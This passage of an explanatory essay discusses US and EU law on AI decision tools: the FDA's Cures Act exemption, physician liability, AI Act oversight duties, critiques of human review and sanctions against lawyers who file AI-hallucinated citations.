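American law on medical software depends partly on whether a doctor is able to check it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but Congress exempted certain decision-support tools in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, a tool must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
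2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them.

An AI system that marks suspicious spots on a breast X-ray fails the first condition, so the FDA regulates it no matter how well its results are explained. A tool that quotes a guideline's threshold for a blood thinner could meet all four conditions. If it does, its maker doesn't have to follow the FDA's device rules, and the doctor becomes the main safeguard.

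In its 2022 guidance on these conditions, the FDA warned of automation bias, especially when software gives a single answer or the decision is urgent. It treated a tool that gave one recommendation, rather than a list of options, as outside the exemption. The agency relaxed this in revised guidance in January 2026, saying it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the tool meets the other conditions.

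The change makes practical sense, since adding bad options to a correct answer doesn't help anyone. But the exemption depends on whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, and a doctor who can review it may still do so badly. CORA showed the skin specialists the passages behind each answer, and some of them still gave up right answers. A tool could meet the fourth condition and mislead doctors in the same way.

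If a patient comes to harm, an American court will usually compare the doctor's treatment with the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this implies for a doctor who follows or overrides a tool:

| The tool recommends | Doctor follows it and the patient is harmed | Doctor overrides it and the patient is harmed |
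|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
| Unusual care | Probably liable | Probably not liable |

On this analysis, the tool's advice makes little difference to liability. The legally safest course for a doctor is to provide standard care, even when the tool has correctly spotted that a patient needs something else. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to use AI as confirmation, which protects patients from strange advice but wastes some good advice. In the blood thinner example, the guideline sets the standard. A doctor who gave the full dose at a clearance of 40 would have departed from it, and the tool's confident wording would be a weak defence.

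Jurors may see things differently. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge invented cases. Doctors who accepted a tool's advice to give standard care faced a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it, but doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care got no similar protection. If real juries reason this way, overriding a tool carries some legal risk even when the doctor follows accepted practice, so the law could add to automation bias.

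### Europe's rule on human oversight

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

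"Authority and support" are the most useful words in that list. A social worker who has two minutes to approve each summary has no real power to reject one, however well trained she is. The experiments with trained doctors in Pakistan and BCG consultants who had been warned in advance suggest that awareness is a weaker safeguard.

The Act requires more than awareness for one use, identifying people from a distance by face or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm the system's match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Two checks help most if the second person doesn't know the first person's verdict.

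The high-risk list includes tools for hiring, deciding who gets public benefits and helping judges research the law. It doesn't include a lawyer's own research tool or a chatbot that a consultant uses to write a report. Most of the documents in the court and consulting cases would therefore fall outside Articles 14 and 26, even in Europe.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An employer or hospital needs to confirm which date applies to its kind of system.

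### Is human review enough?

All these rules assume that the person reviewing an answer can do it well. Green (2022) rejects that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some prohibited decisions without human involvement, some stressed that officials could override the algorithm, and others required the human contribution to be meaningful. He found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. People often defer to bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often do so wrongly.

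Green's second objection is that human oversight can make a faulty tool seem acceptable. An agency that would not let an unreliable algorithm decide by itself may adopt it once an official has to approve each result. If the official catches few errors, the public gets the faulty decisions along with a false sense of security.

He proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. A London council that wanted AI summaries of care records would first have to test whether social workers notice when a summary understates a woman's illnesses. This standard is demanding, but the hiring experiment suggests why it is needed. Reviewers there followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly, so an employer could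 not have used their approval to judge whether the shortlist was fair.

Green's evidence comes mostly from older tools, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. An official can't look up the right score the way a lawyer can look up a case. Unreliable human review can also still be useful. When the skin specialists' own first answer was right, they rejected most of CORA's wrong answers, though they also rejected many correct ones.

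In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines who takes the blame when oversight fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the nearest person absorbs the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators took much of the blame, even though a light in the control room showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was stuck open.

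Most of the lawyers in the court cases don't fit this description. Seth chose ChatGPT, had access to a legal database and could have asked for more time. The junior lawyer in the same case comes closer, because he had to sign work he had no authority to question. So does a nurse who gives the wrong dose from a prescribing sheet that doesn't show that an AI tool was used. A hospital doctor may be somewhere in between if her employer chose the tool and then shortened her appointments because it was supposed to save time.

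Defenders of the signature rule have a good reply to both writers. The rule makes the duty clear, because everyone can see whose name is on the document. Courts can apply it easily, since they don't have to inspect the software or find out who typed the question. It is also already law, and it covers invented citations whether they came from a person or a machine. A signer who knows she will be held responsible for the document has a reason to read it, which a general policy of "human oversight" may not give her.

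Making the person who signs responsible for errors works best when a competent person can do the check in the time available. A lawyer can look up 40 cases in a working day, but a doctor can't reread a 500-page record before each appointment to find out what a summary omitted, and threatening her with a penalty won't change that. Requiring her signature identifies someone to blame but catches few errors. Her employer would have to give her more time, or a shorter list of things to verify, before it could fairly hold her responsible for the errors that remain.

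### Do sanctions work?

Penalties for lawyers have ranged from the $250 fine in the settlement case to more than $100,000 for a lawyer in Oregon, whose case heise online describes. In Florida, an appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, and Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that he received a fine and a disciplinary referral. In England, Sharp considers public criticism alone insufficient except in rare cases. Judges there can also order the lawyer to pay wasted costs, refer the matter to a regulator or, for deliberate deceit, start proceedings for contempt of court, which carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Sharp and her fellow judge didn't bring contempt proceedings against the two lawyers in Ayinde, according to New Law Journal (2025).

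Lawyers tend to face harsher penalties for lying about an error than for making it. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, Mullane (2026) extended a lawyer's six-month suspension from a federal appeals court to the immigration courts. The lawyer had filed a brief containing hallucinations and then made false statements about his use of AI. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases, although Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had also neglected clients and misled courts in other matters. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed false quotations on mistakenly filing a draft and didn't mention AI. The Justice Department's investigators found that he had intentionally breached his duty of candour.

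Opponents who find the errors aren't always paid. Overstock's lawyers listed the false citations in the Kansas case, but the fines went to the court. Under Rule 11, a judge who acts on her own initiative can't award the other side its legal fees. However, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered his AI use. Payments like this could encourage opponents, who have the strongest motive to check, to do so more often.

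Typical fines are too small to make a careful check worth its cost. The unchecked brief with 40 citations has a 55% chance of containing an error. Reading every cited case cuts that chance to 15%, but it takes over five hours and costs $1,600 at an assumed $300 an hour. If judges notice and punish one faulty brief in ten with a $3,000 fine, the check saves the lawyer $120 in expected fines. The fine alone would justify the check only if it reached $40,000. Courts could get a similar effect by catching more errors, for example by running every brief through a citation checker. Many lawyers read their cases anyway, out of duty to their clients or fear for their reputation.

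Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for the Maryland State Bar Association, uses Charlotin's database to argue that judges are cracking down. Her own figures for the United States suggest otherwise:

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the database | 524 | 668 |
| With a fine or other payment | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
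| With a disciplinary referral | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The number of decisions rose while the share with a penalty fell by more than half. The mix of lawyers and people representing themselves barely changed, so it can't explain the fall. Some of the difference will disappear, because courts can take months to impose penalties. In the Court of Chancery case, ten months passed between the brief and the fine. Judges may also have become used to the problem and may now respond to minor errors with a warning.

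The rising number of decisions can't show that sanctions have failed, because it also rises as more people use AI and as judges and opponents learn to look for errors. Sanctions add to the count too, since a written order punishing a lawyer is itself an entry. The count also depends on who compiles it. In early June 2026, according to the UNC Law Library, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had marked 889 and 797.

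A fall in the count wouldn't prove that sanctions work either, because better tools would reduce false citations even if lawyers didn't change their behaviour. Individual cases don't settle whether sanctions work, but getting caught doesn't deter everyone. The lawyer in Mississippi filed invented cases again two months after her hearing.

Researchers could use Florida's courts to test whether rules on AI reduce false citations. Some local courts there introduced their own rules before a statewide rule replaced them, and others didn't. Researchers could take random samples of briefs from both groups, filed before and after the local rules began, and check every citation. If the share of briefs with a false citation fell further in the courts with rules, the rules probably helped, because better AI tools would have reached both groups. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% in one group alone, researchers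 would need about 4,700 briefs from each period. That is too many to check by hand, but an automatic checker could flag suspicious citations for a person to check.
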